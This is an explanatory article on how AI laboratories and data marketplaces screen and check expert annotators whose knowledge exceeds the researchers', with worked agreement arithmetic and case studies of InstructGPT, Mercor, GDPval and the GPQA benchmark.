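# Calibrating expert annotators who know more than the researchers checking them

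## Why researcher answer keys fail when the annotator knows more

An expert annotator is a specialist whom an AI laboratory or its contractor hires to write, compare or grade an AI model's answers. For example, mathematicians check proofs, programmers choose between two fixes for the same bug, and physicians grade medical advice. The laboratory uses their work to train and test its models, so it needs to know how often they are right. For simpler work, researchers typically answer some of the questions themselves and see whether the annotator agrees. This works as long as the researchers know the answers, but checking a mathematician's work is harder when the laboratory hired the mathematician because nobody on its own staff could judge the proofs.

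This checking is usually called annotator calibration, which means bringing an annotator's judgments into line with a standard and measuring how close they are. Forecasters instead use "calibration" to mean the accuracy of stated probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence turn out right. Someone can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still be useless as an annotator, for example by saying "50%" to every question in a yes-or-no test where half the correct answers are yes.

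### From comparisons to a reward model

Much of what annotators produce is preference data, records of which of two or more AI answers a person judged better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write each record as a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the answer the annotator preferred. From many such records a laboratory trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will judge better and gives every answer a score. It then adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they depend on the same data.)

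The best-documented case is still InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. For each pair, the difference between the two scores stands for the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

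P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice. A two-point lead raises the leader's chance to 88%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the annotator chose. Suppose answer A is better and leads by two points. The penalty is 0.13 if the annotator picked A, but 2.13 if the annotator picked B by mistake, and training then moves the scores in B's favour.

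Scattered mistakes of this sort do limited damage because correct labels on similar answers offset them. Consistent mistakes are worse, because nothing in the data contradicts them and the reward model learns them as preferences. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a mild case of this in their own work. They had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers. To save money, they also had only one contractor label most comparisons, which left few second opinions to catch an individual's errors.

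### Screening against gold labels

A gold label is an answer that the tester treats as correct when testing an annotator, and an answer key is a set of gold labels. OpenAI's researchers wrote their own answer key by ranking some model answers and flagging some sensitive passages. They asked the candidates to do the same and applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also graded the candidates' writing and asked them which kinds of sensitive speech they felt able to recognise.

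Early RLHF teams found that paid annotators were often labelling something other than what the researchers had in mind. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one early team dealt with this by staying in close touch with its annotators, and reached 77% agreement with them. Later projects also checked for agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the researchers sampled at least 10% of every batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, annotators went through a calibration phase, and only those who agreed often enough with expert labels moved on to live work.

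Other checks need no answer key. For its large multilingual preference dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used attention tests and asked annotators for written reasons for 28% of the choices. It removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks. Its auditors looked for problems such as copied text and reasons that seemed to be written by an AI tool. These checks still work with experts, because a researcher who cannot follow a proof can still notice a pasted paragraph. But they test effort, so they don't detect mistakes made by a diligent expert.

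Formal models of annotator quality have much the same focus. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), the annotator chooses a quality level between 0 and 1 in response to a contract. Cai and Li, who study ordinary users rather than paid staff, put attentiveness on a similar scale, from 0, where the person flips a coin, to 1, where the person picks each answer as often as the whole population would. That scale cannot represent someone who is right where most people are wrong. If 40% of people prefer the correct answer, a person at 1 picks it 40% of the time.

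### The turn to specialists

The InstructGPT contractors were educated generalists. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, notes that about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree, although only 19 contractors answered OpenAI's survey. Their general instruction was to skip any item they lacked the expertise to judge. That rule was workable in 2022 because open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts. It works poorly for a model that people consult about drug interactions or measure theory, because the skipped items are the ones where the model most needs correcting. Cai and Li point out that prompts have since spread to topics that hired annotators may not know. A generalist who rates these prompts instead of skipping them can judge the responses only by their fluency and confident tone.

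From about 2024, laboratories increasingly sought annotators with credentials. The public evidence for this comes from the market for data work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes developers running short of fresh public text and paying for new human-made data, with firms such as Turing and Mercor entering the business and Meta buying a stake in the older firm Scale AI. Laboratories have published little about their reasons, so it is partly an inference that they needed experts to improve their models in specialist subjects. But it is hard to see how a laboratory could improve a model's graduate-level chemistry using judgments from people who had to skip the chemistry.

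### How a good judge fails the test

Take a set of yes-or-no items, such as whether a given proof contains an error. Each has a definite answer. The researchers' key is right on 70% of them. An expert is right on 95%, and the expert's mistakes have nothing to do with the researchers' mistakes. Since there are only two possible answers, the expert matches the key whenever both are right and also whenever both are wrong:

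0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68

So a person who is nearly always right has only 68% agreement with the researchers' key. An annotator who learned the subject from the same sources as the researchers might, out of 100 items, correctly answer the 70 that the researchers got right, repeat their mistakes on 25 others, and answer the last 5 correctly. This annotator would have 75% accuracy but 95% agreement, so a laboratory that hires by agreement would choose them and reject the expert.

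| Annotator | Right answers | Agreement with a key that is 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 70% |
| Expert, independent mistakes | 95% | 68% |
| As good as the researchers, independent mistakes | 70% | 58% |
| Coin flipper | 50% | 50% |
| Shares most of the researchers' mistakes | 75% | 95% |

As long as an annotator's mistakes are independent of the researchers', agreement with the key still rises with skill, so even this bad key would rank the first four people correctly. They could still fail a fixed cutoff, because nobody with independent mistakes can expect to score above 70%. OpenAI's 75% threshold, applied to such a key, would tend to exclude even a perfect judge, and the 90% rule in *Safe RLHF* would be stricter still. Shared mistakes do more harm because they also distort the ranking.

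Real tests are also short, which adds luck. In *HPSv3* (2025), a project on judging AI-made images, candidates had to get at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs right. Under that rule and the imaginary 70% key, the expert would pass about 18% of the time and the annotator who shares the researchers' mistakes more than 99% of the time. (The project's actual key came from 20 professional artists, so this says something about the rule and nothing about the project.)

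What happens after the test may matter more. On average, the expert and the key disagree on 32 items in 100, and the expert is right on 28.5 of them. A researcher who treats each disagreement as the expert's mistake is therefore wrong about nine times in ten, and an expert who learns to reproduce the key drops from 95% accuracy to 70%. Training annotators to match the key is half of what annotator calibration means, and here it removes the accuracy the laboratory paid for.

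The key's 70% accuracy is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the key were right 95% of the time, the same expert would agree with it on 90.5% of items and pass most ordinary cutoffs. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how accurate their keys are in specialist fields. The two-answer format also has a small effect. With many possible wrong answers, the expert and the key would seldom give the same wrong one, and the expert's 68% agreement would fall towards 66.5%.

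### Other reasons to disagree

The obvious remedy for a wrong key is a better one, and *PLLuM* and *HPSv3* both used specialists' labels for theirs. This helps, but it leaves open how anyone knows the specialists were right. The artists in *HPSv3* reached a convergence rate of 80% among themselves.

Sometimes the researchers have no answer key at all. If two mathematicians disagree about whether a lemma holds, there is a right answer, but the researchers have no way to find it. The usual procedure is adjudication, a further review that needs someone at least as competent as the people who disagree. OpenAI's researchers answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, which is sensible for questions about what the company wants but can't settle whether a lemma holds. The laboratory can ask more mathematicians and count votes, but that helps only to the extent that they don't share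 the same mistake (the problem of correlated error). Research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't judge unaided, starts from the same problem.

Some questions have no single right answer. If two explanations are correct but one is brief and the other thorough, competent people will keep disagreeing about which is better. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models apply a user's stored preferences only where they fit, gave every item to three annotators and kept only the items on which all three agreed. It dropped, for example, cases involving an unusual formatting style that some people find readable and others find out of place in formal messages. This makes the test cleaner, but a laboratory training a model for the public can't exclude such questions so easily, because users will ask them anyway.

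In Cai and Li's model, if 60% of people prefer answer A, two annotators who are "perfect" by their definition will agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), even though neither has made a mistake. Marking one of them down for departing from a gold label would measure only which answer the researcher happened to prefer.

The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes these cases by what gives an annotator's judgment its weight. On the "extension" model, annotators stand in for the designers and try to answer as the designers would. On the "evidence" model, they provide evidence about something independent of the designers' views, either a fact or what a community thinks. On the "authority" model, they have a right to decide because they represent the public. Gold labels written by the designers suit only the extension model.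 The researchers' key can hardly be wrong about what company policy requires, since their view is the standard. But their view on whether a drug dose is safe is just more evidence, and probably weaker than the physician's.

A laboratory might reply that it is still extending its own wishes, because it wants the truth about the dose. Coyne grants that the two models can fit together in this case. But the annotators should then be people who are good at tracking the truth rather than matching the designers, so the test still needs the same change. Coyne advises breaking annotation into separate dimensions and checking each in its own way. A physician comparing two answers might face a question of fact (the dose), a question of policy (whether to recommend seeing a doctor) and a question of taste (how much detail to give). A single "which is better?" label mixes all three, and so does any agreement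 score computed from it. The argument is conceptual and Coyne doesn't test it on data, but it explains well why a low score is so hard to interpret.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently judgments repeat, across people or over time. Validity is whether the judgments are right about what they are meant to measure. Agreement between annotators measures reliability, and agreement with a key measures validity only to the extent that the key is right.

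When two annotators give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement limits how accurate they can be on average. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had had one right answer, the annotators' average accuracy could not have been above about 86%. Many of the comparisons surely had no single right answer, so this limit is only an illustration. High agreement, however, does not guarantee high accuracy. Two physicians who learned the same outdated guideline can give the same wrong answer in every case.

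OpenAI hired a separate group of annotators without a screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did. Screening did not visibly make annotators more consistent with one another, and we can't tell from either percentage which group judged better.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar case that is closer to expert work. Its researchers gave 209 items, including mathematics and logical reasoning, to highly educated annotators with special training and to members of the general public. Each person judged which of two answers was better or whether they were equal. The trained group matched an AI labeller on 64% of items, and the public did on 44%. The trained group may have been more accurate, but these figures don't prove it, because the AI labeller was not an answer key. Training may have taught the group to look for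 the same features that the AI labeller rewards, whether or not those features make an answer correct.

### What laboratories disclose

Very little of this can be checked on the laboratories' own data. Chalkidis reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published up to 2025 about how they select and prepare preference annotators. Most of the detail comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's reports after InstructGPT add nothing on the subject. Anthropic's early RLHF team did not filter annotators by agreement and hoped that variety would make up for the lack of filtering. Anthropic's reports on later models mention the kinds of task workers do and the outside platforms that manage them. Meta described a multi-step assessment for Llama 2, which may have applied only to people writing answers. Chalkidis found no information about Alibaba's Qwen models or Google's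 Gemma models.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on openness in 2025. The companies averaged 31% of the available points for disclosing how they acquire training data. Google and Meta got 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI 0%. The items on human-made data cover its sources, the instructions to workers, and their pay, location and protections. None covers how often the workers were right or how anyone checked their work, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing either.

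Academic research is more open, but papers usually omit how annotators were trained. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing, after testing the model against labels that people had agreed on. The papers reported annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks and their training for 18.7%, and released guidelines for 34.1%. Papers that used annotators to evaluate models reported less than papers that built datasets.

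For these reasons, most evidence on expert error comes from public benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with published answers, and from studies in which several experts grade the same material. Outsiders can recheck published answers, and some projects also release their reviewers' disagreements. Experts probably make the same kinds of errors in private preference data, but the error rates may differ. Benchmark makers look for questions with one defensible answer, and they pay contributors and review their work differently. Writing a hard question and its answer is also a different task from repeatedly choosing between two model-written answers.

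## How professionals are hired and screened for AI training and grading

Laboratories find many of their specialists through expert marketplaces, companies that recruit professionals, screen them and place them on a client's project. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write down in detail what good work looks like, according to 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

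Mercor, founded in 2023, is a useful case because it publishes its rules for applicants. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote that more than five million experts "in our network" were getting paid to train AI models. But 科技迷M reports that Mercor puts the number of professionals who work on its platform each week at about 30,000. That is about 0.6% of five million, so most of the network is idle in any given week, and the larger number is a poor guide to how many people have passed the checks below.

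### The application and the AI interview

Applicants to Mercor upload a résumé, complete assessments, confirm their right to work and sit an interview with an AI, though the steps vary by role. Mercor's *AI Interview* page describes a session of about 20 minutes in which the software asks questions suited to the role, then transcribes and scores the answers. Some interviews cover the applicant's technical experience, and others test language or reasoning. Mercor calls the AI interview its "standard and only method" of screening candidates, although other pages describe several further tests. Applicants can practise as often as they like and retake the real interview up to three times. Mercor asks them to save retakes for technical problems, and hiring managers can see how many they used.

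An AI can probably ask a chemist better questions than a human recruiter can. But the laboratory wants the chemist because its models still make mistakes in chemistry, and an AI interviewer may accept the same mistakes from a candidate. Researchers who check experts against a faulty answer key have the same problem. Mercor could test for it by comparing interview scores with the quality of people's later work, but it doesn't say on the page whether it does.

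Mercor's assessments are written forms, multiple-choice quizzes and sometimes practical tasks. According to the company's *Assessments* page, they test how well applicants know their field, handle realistic problems, follow instructions and write clearly. Most allow only one submission. Human reviewers may look at the answers, and projects can give the same assessment different weight. The page doesn't specify who decides which answers are right.

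Mercor offers some work on the basis of earlier interviews and assessments. This saves everyone time, but it means that one mistaken pass can put the same person on several projects. Mercor earns its margin only when someone accepts a role, which gives it a reason to let people through. It also has a reason to screen carefully, because clients who receive bad work can go elsewhere, but only if they can recognise that the work is bad.

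### Background checks and trial tasks

According to Mercor's *Background Check* page, outside firms look for criminal convictions and, depending on the field and the country, for sanctions, professional discipline and lawsuits over fraud or malpractice. Mercor verifies identity separately. A clean result lasts five years. In the page's summary line, Mercor also promises "credential" verification, but the steps listed underneath don't include confirming degrees with the universities that awarded them. Mercor may do this elsewhere. If it doesn't, the screening might not catch someone who invented a doctorate in physics, though a disciplinary database would expose a lawyer who had been struck off.

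Some projects add a paid trial. Mercor's *Work Trials* page describes a four-to-six-hour task that resembles the real job and must be completed without help. The project lead reviews the result and decides whether the candidate passes. Candidates get paid either way, as long as they made an honest effort, but they receive no individual feedback.

The trial is the most direct test in the sequence because the candidate does the work instead of talking about it. The project lead still has to judge that work, and a lead without medical training could miss a wrong dose. Candidates also get no feedback, so one who was right and failed anyway has no obvious way to point this out.

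### Review by other workers, and removal

科技迷M follows one worker from application to paid work. Katya (a pseudonym) had been a freelance journalist and then a content marketer. An AI called Melvin interviewed her, and her offer came with a contract, a background check and monitoring software for her computer. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot, writing ideal answers and writing a rubric for each question, a list of criteria for grading an answer. Each task took hours, and workers at a later stage then reviewed it. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client".

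That project paused after two days and never resumed. The next offer gave Katya 45 minutes between signing and a group introduction on Zoom. She then rated chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English, for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. This is one person's account, but it shows that a worker's background can fit the task only loosely.

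Colleagues can also endorse each other through Mercor's weekly surveys, though they may endorse pleasant teammates more often than accurate ones. The two main grounds for removal on Mercor's *Project Offboarding* page are breaking the rules, for example by falsifying work or misusing AI, and poor performance. Poor performance covers missed deadlines, substandard work, and repeated revisions combined with poor communication. The project lead may first set a trial period with specific targets, and the project team can end the contract if nothing improves.

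The table shows who judges each step and what that judge could catch or miss. The last two columns are inferences from how the steps work, because Mercor's pages give no error rates.

| Step | Judge | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | AI interviewer | Vague or invented experience | Mistakes the AI would also make |
| Assessments | Scoring rules, sometimes a human reviewer | Gaps in knowledge, unclear writing | Errors in the expected answers |
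| Background check | Outside screening firm | Convictions, professional discipline | Honest incompetence |
| Work trial | Project lead | Weak work on a realistic task | Errors outside the lead's knowledge |
| Review of finished tasks | Other workers | One person's slips | Mistakes the reviewers share |
| Removal | Project lead and team | Lateness, repeated poor work | Polished answers that are wrong |

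### Fraud and undisclosed AI use

All these checks work only if the person who passed them is the one doing the work. Forbes reported, citing multiple sources, that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get past the company's identity checks and work for it.

The trade in accounts is better documented. Briefly's *AI training is booming* recounts that Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters raised the matter. The main AI-training companies said they ban the resale of accounts and have safeguards against it, but supposedly verified accounts stayed on sale. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated the same trade on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for AI-training work. A buyer takes over the account's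 standing, so a project could record a physician as the rater while a stranger gives the medical ratings.

Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct* page says the company monitors activity on projects to protect the integrity of the work and confirm who is doing it. Its rules forbid experts to share accounts, delegate work, hide their location behind a VPN or use AI for substantive content without disclosing it, and Mercor can cut or take back pay for violations. Watching someone's screen may reveal that another person or a chatbot is doing the work, but it doesn't reveal a genuine expert's mistakes.

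Undisclosed chatbot use is harder to identify. Under Mercor's *LLM Usage Policy*, experts may use a chatbot to fix grammar or lightly adjust their phrasing, but not to rate model answers, write justifications or predict what code will do. One reason given is that many prompts are designed to fool even the best models, so a chatbot is likely to rate the answers to them incorrectly. iMerit, another marketplace, adds in *AI Training & Integrity* that pasting project material into a chatbot could leak a client's confidential information.

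Mercor also tells its experts that it is generally apparent whether a person or a model wrote something. This assurance is weak because the company knows only about the cases it caught, which were presumably the obvious ones. An expert could also ask a chatbot which answer is better and then write the justification in their own words, leaving nothing odd in the text. The policy gives no figure for how often any of this happens. Experts who consult the same chatbot will also agree with each other more often, so agreement statistics would make the problem look like an improvement.

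### Credentials as evidence of skill

A genuine degree has an advantage over the tests described so far because the people who awarded it knew the subject. A laboratory that can't examine a mathematician can rely on the university that did. But the university's examination was general and may be decades old. A doctorate in algebra shows that its holder could once produce good work in algebra. It is weaker evidence that the holder will notice a subtle gap in the fortieth machine-written proof of the day, which may be in a different branch of mathematics.

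For *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota interviewed expert labelers in different fields on platforms including Surge AI and Outlier. Pota found that developers and platforms define an expert as someone with a master's degree or doctorate in the relevant field, but that in practice the platforms granted the title opaquely and withdrew it arbitrarily. Interviews can't establish how common this is. Where it happens, whether a dataset's labelers are described as "experts" depends partly on a platform's unexplained decisions.

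Pota also makes a more basic argument, that training on human judgments works best when reviewers converge on one answer. That suits mathematics and much of science, but humanities scholars are supposed to argue with each other. Pota says the process therefore narrows their expertise to remembering facts, and that the word "expert" mainly serves to make the labels look legitimate. The first claim seems right for any project that discards disagreement. The second is too strong in general, because remembering facts is useful. A historian who catches a false date has improved the data, even if the rating form has no room for the historian's view of what caused the war.

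In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, the sociologist Casilli criticises Scale AI, citing an investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored. It reported that thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" sat idle for months while other people did the work for minimal pay. Casilli says the educated annotators were hired to impress investors, though this motive is his interpretation. The accusation still gives laboratories buying data a reason to ask whether the people whose degrees appear in the sales material produced the labels.

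### GDPval: professionals compare work blind

OpenAI has published a much fuller account of how it screened professionals, though for a benchmark rather than its private preference data. The benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

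Contributors needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14 years. They also needed a strong résumé showing recognition and promotion, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants qualified to contribute tasks.

An OpenAI model then screened each task for problems such as missing files, and the experts could ignore its suggestions. Each task then had at least three human reviews. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements, someone from the same occupation checked that it was realistic and possible to complete, and a third reviewer worked with the author on revisions. Tasks received five reviews on average.

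At first, OpenAI's own researchers read every task and made reviewers of the contributors whose tasks were consistently good. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who picked and trained others, while the researchers continued spot-checking. So people who mostly don't practise the occupations chose the first reviewers. That may be acceptable for choosing task writers, since an outsider can often tell whether a request is clear and complete. It would be riskier for choosing people to judge whether a legal argument is sound.

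For grading, OpenAI used 220 tasks that it calls the "gold subset", although they have no answer key. Professionals from the relevant occupation saw the request, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained their ranking. The main results come from comparing AI work with a human professional's. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

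Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgment 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders of the same work is then:

agreement = average of (1 − |first score − second score|)

Opposite choices count as 0, identical ones as 1, and a tie against a clear choice as 0.5. The professionals averaged 70.8%, while two people flipping coins would average 50%.

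The graders agreed most about the weaker models, partly because weak work is easier to spot and partly because chance agreement is higher when one side wins most comparisons. GPT-4o's work beat the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons. Two graders who each chose the AI at random 12.5% of the time, with no ties, would agree on about 78% of items (0.125² + 0.875²). High agreement about a model that rarely wins is therefore poor evidence of careful grading.

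OpenAI also asked other professionals to review cases that GPT-5 had lost and rate how bad the failure was. In about 23% of these ratings, the second professional thought GPT-5's work was better. Some of this disagreement is presumably a matter of taste, since graders considered style and layout as well as correctness. Nobody adjudicated the cases, so we can't tell how often the first grader was wrong.

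Grading on this scale is expensive. Each model produced three attempts at each task and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model at more than an hour each. OpenAI therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, close to the 70.8% rate at which they agreed with one another, though neither figure measures accuracy. The grader agreed less with people about the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that it favours answers like its own, and do not consider it a full substitute for professionals.

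### A separate team that could exclude annotators

Researchers who choose their own annotators could, even unintentionally, drop those whose answers spoil the result. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a study at the AI company Cohere. They were testing a new metric for search systems. An AI judge ranks the documents found for each query, and a rubric of five yes-or-no criteria puts the scores for different queries on one scale. The "calibration" in the title therefore refers to AI judgments, and the human annotators checked the result.

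The study paid $35 an hour to 46 outside contractors, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded. Each contest compared two search systems' top-five lists for the same query. Contractors saw all the documents in random order, without knowing which system each came from, and graded them from 0 (off topic) to 4 (fully resolves the query). Each contractor's vote went to the list with the better grades, and a majority of three contractors' votes decided each contest.

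A subject degree presumably helped the annotators understand the documents, but the study hardly tested their expertise. The guidelines required them to take the text at face value, and Schmidt and colleagues say the grades measure perceived relevance, not factual correctness. A clear explanation built on a wrong formula could earn full marks. The findings therefore apply more to preference data about whether an answer addresses the question than to data about whether the answer is true.

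Two contractors judging the same contest chose the same list 72.1% of the time, close to the 70.8% in GDPval and the 72.6% among InstructGPT's screened contractors. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so the similarity is probably a coincidence, but a degree or a long career doesn't guarantee more agreement than OpenAI got from educated generalists in 2022.

Averaging helped. The reliability of one person's grade was 0.572 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* people from the reliability *r* of one:

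reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For three people this gives 0.80, almost exactly the 0.802 that Schmidt and colleagues report for the panel averages. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but not mistakes that the panel members share.

A separate team recruited the contractors, handled quality control and managed all contact with them, and an information barrier kept that team apart from the researchers. The team could exclude a contractor only for reasons unconnected with either metric, such as low agreement with the other annotators or failed attention checks. The attention checks were irrelevant documents included in some contests, and any grade above 0 for one cancelled that contractor's review of the contest.

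Schmidt and colleagues excluded one person, who is not among the 46. In 185 contests, only one of the two metrics, the new or the conventional, picked the same winner as the contractors. The study's main result is that the new metric did so in 72.4% of these contests. Restoring the excluded person's 14 reviews changed the figure to 72.3%.

So the exclusion didn't produce the result, and could hardly have done so, since 14 reviews are about 1.5% of the total. A marketplace that removed a fifth of its physicians for disagreeing with their colleagues could change its data much more, and might be removing the ones who were right. Any laboratory could publish its number of exclusions and repeat its analysis with the missing reviews restored, which would show how much the exclusions changed the results, though not whether the excluded people were wrong.

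## How GPQA checked expert answers that its authors could not judge

GPQA is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which Rein, Hou and colleagues released in 2023. The name stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". A question is Google-proof if clever people from other fields still get it wrong after searching the web. The team wanted such questions for experiments in scalable oversight, where supervisors have to oversee work beyond their own expertise. It paid specialists to write questions and answers in subjects such as organic chemistry, but it too had little ability to judge the answers.

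The graders in OpenAI's GDPval only compared pieces of work, so GDPval needed no answer key. GPQA did need one, and built it by testing whether other specialists, working alone, would arrive at the question writer's answer.

### The five steps

1. A specialist who has a doctorate or is working towards one writes a question with four options and explains which is right.
2. Another specialist in the same field answers it, then sees the writer's answer and comments on the question.
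3. The writer revises the question.
4. A further specialist answers the revised version.
5. Three highly skilled people from other fields try it, with unrestricted use of the web.

The specialists in steps 2 and 4 are the expert validators, and the people in step 5 are the non-expert validators. An expert validator has to choose an option before seeing the writer's choice. This is an advantage over ordinary review, because a confident explanation can easily persuade someone who reads the finished answer first.

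Each question was revised only once, and some mistakes survived. One physics question asked about the Kraus operators of a quantum state, but Kraus operators describe a process that acts on a state, such as noise. The first expert validator liked the question and noted that a solver could find the right option by elimination. The second noticed the faulty wording, but only after the question had been revised. The question also contained an error in a formula, yet a physicist who contacted the team after the release could still tell which option was right. Experts can therefore agree on an answer even when the question is defective.

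### What the bonuses rewarded

Writers earned a bonus when an expert validator chose their answer, which rewarded clear questions with an answer that other specialists could reach. They earned another when a non-expert did not choose it, which rewarded difficulty. Writers could also earn the non-expert bonus with a wrong answer or a question that made no sense, so only the expert bonus gave them a reason to get the answer right.

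Non-experts received a large bonus for choosing the question writer's answer. On a flat fee, they could have picked an option after two minutes, so their failures would have been weak evidence that the questions were hard.

All these rules counted an answer as correct if it matched the writer's, because the team had no other answer to base payments on. This gave writers a financial reason to choose material that most people in the subfield know and nobody outside it does, and to avoid true results that few colleagues have heard of.

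*QuALITY* (2021), an earlier benchmark of questions about long texts, also paid its writers bonuses for hard questions and gave them detailed feedback from validators. Those writers averaged $21.05 an hour, while GPQA's experts averaged almost $100. A patient reader can settle a dispute about a QuALITY answer by rereading the text, but GPQA's questions come with no such text, so its team had to pay for more expert opinions.

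The dataset cost about $120,000, not counting the salary of David Rein, who led the project. A rough estimate is two hours of paid time per question: 30 minutes for writing, 15 for each of two expert validators and 20 for each of three non-experts. By that estimate, half the time went to showing that the question was hard and only a quarter to checking its answer. The non-experts' actual share was probably larger, because they took longer than 20 minutes.

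### What 65%, 74% and 34% mean

Expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The team then read all their comments. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the validator described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases in the writer's favour raises the figure to 74%:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.74

For the second figure, the team discounted mistakes that the validators later recognized as their own. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) wrongly describes it as expert accuracy after discounting questions that the experts found to be flawed. Any flawed questions are mostly in the remaining 26%, along with mistakes that the validators never noticed.

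The correction is also one-sided, because nobody searched the matches for validators who had picked the writer's answer for a bad reason. With four options, random guessing produces 25% agreement. If every validator who didn't know the answer had guessed at random, 65% agreement would mean that validators knew the answer only about 53% of the time.

Non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and chose the writer's answer 34% of the time, nine points better than guessing. All three percentages cover every question the team collected, before it cut the set to 448.

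The most selective subset is GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions. A question qualified if both expert validators chose the writer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. At least two of the three non-experts also had to get it wrong, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026).

Researchers now often treat Diamond as clean. *Lie to Me* (2026), which studies whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints that influenced them, uses both Diamond and MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions in which about 6.7% of the answers are wrong. The paper treats Diamond as cleaner because domain experts validated it.

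### How many wrong answers could pass

Whether Diamond deserves this trust depends on how often two specialists would both choose the same wrong answer as the writer. The team never measured how often this happens.

Suppose that 10% of writers' answers are wrong and that a validator picks the true answer 70% of the time. The other 30% is spread evenly over the three remaining options. When the writer is wrong, the writer's choice is one of those three, so a validator matches it 10% of the time. Now take 1,000 questions and accept those on which both validators agree with the writer:

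correct answers accepted: 900 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 441

wrong answers accepted: 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

Two matches cut the error rate from 10% to about 0.2%, or one wrong answer in 442 accepted, without anyone on the team needing to know chemistry.

This works when the validators' mistakes are independent of the writer's. Suppose instead that the writer's mistake is a common misconception, taught in the same courses the validators took, and each validator has a 50% chance of sharing it. Then 25 of the 100 wrong answers pass (100 × 0.5 × 0.5), and about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

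| Chance that a validator matches a wrong answer | Wrong answers among those accepted | Expected number in a set of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | fewer than 1 |
| 25% | 1.4% | 3 |
| 50% | 5.4% | 11 |
| 70% | 10% | 20 |

In the last row, validators match wrong answers as often as right ones, so the two checks don't help. A third validator would cut the 0.2% in the first row to 0.03%, but the 5.4% in the 50% row only to 3.9%.

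We can't tell from the agreement rate which row GPQA is in. A single validator would agree with the writer 64% of the time in the first row, where the dataset is good, and 68% of the time in the 50% row, where it is fairly bad. The actual rate of 65% is compatible with either.

The filter also discards many correct answers. In the example, it rejects 459 of the 900, including any that only the writer knew enough to get right. This loss matters less for a benchmark, which needs only a few hundred good questions, than for a laboratory that pays for rare knowledge.

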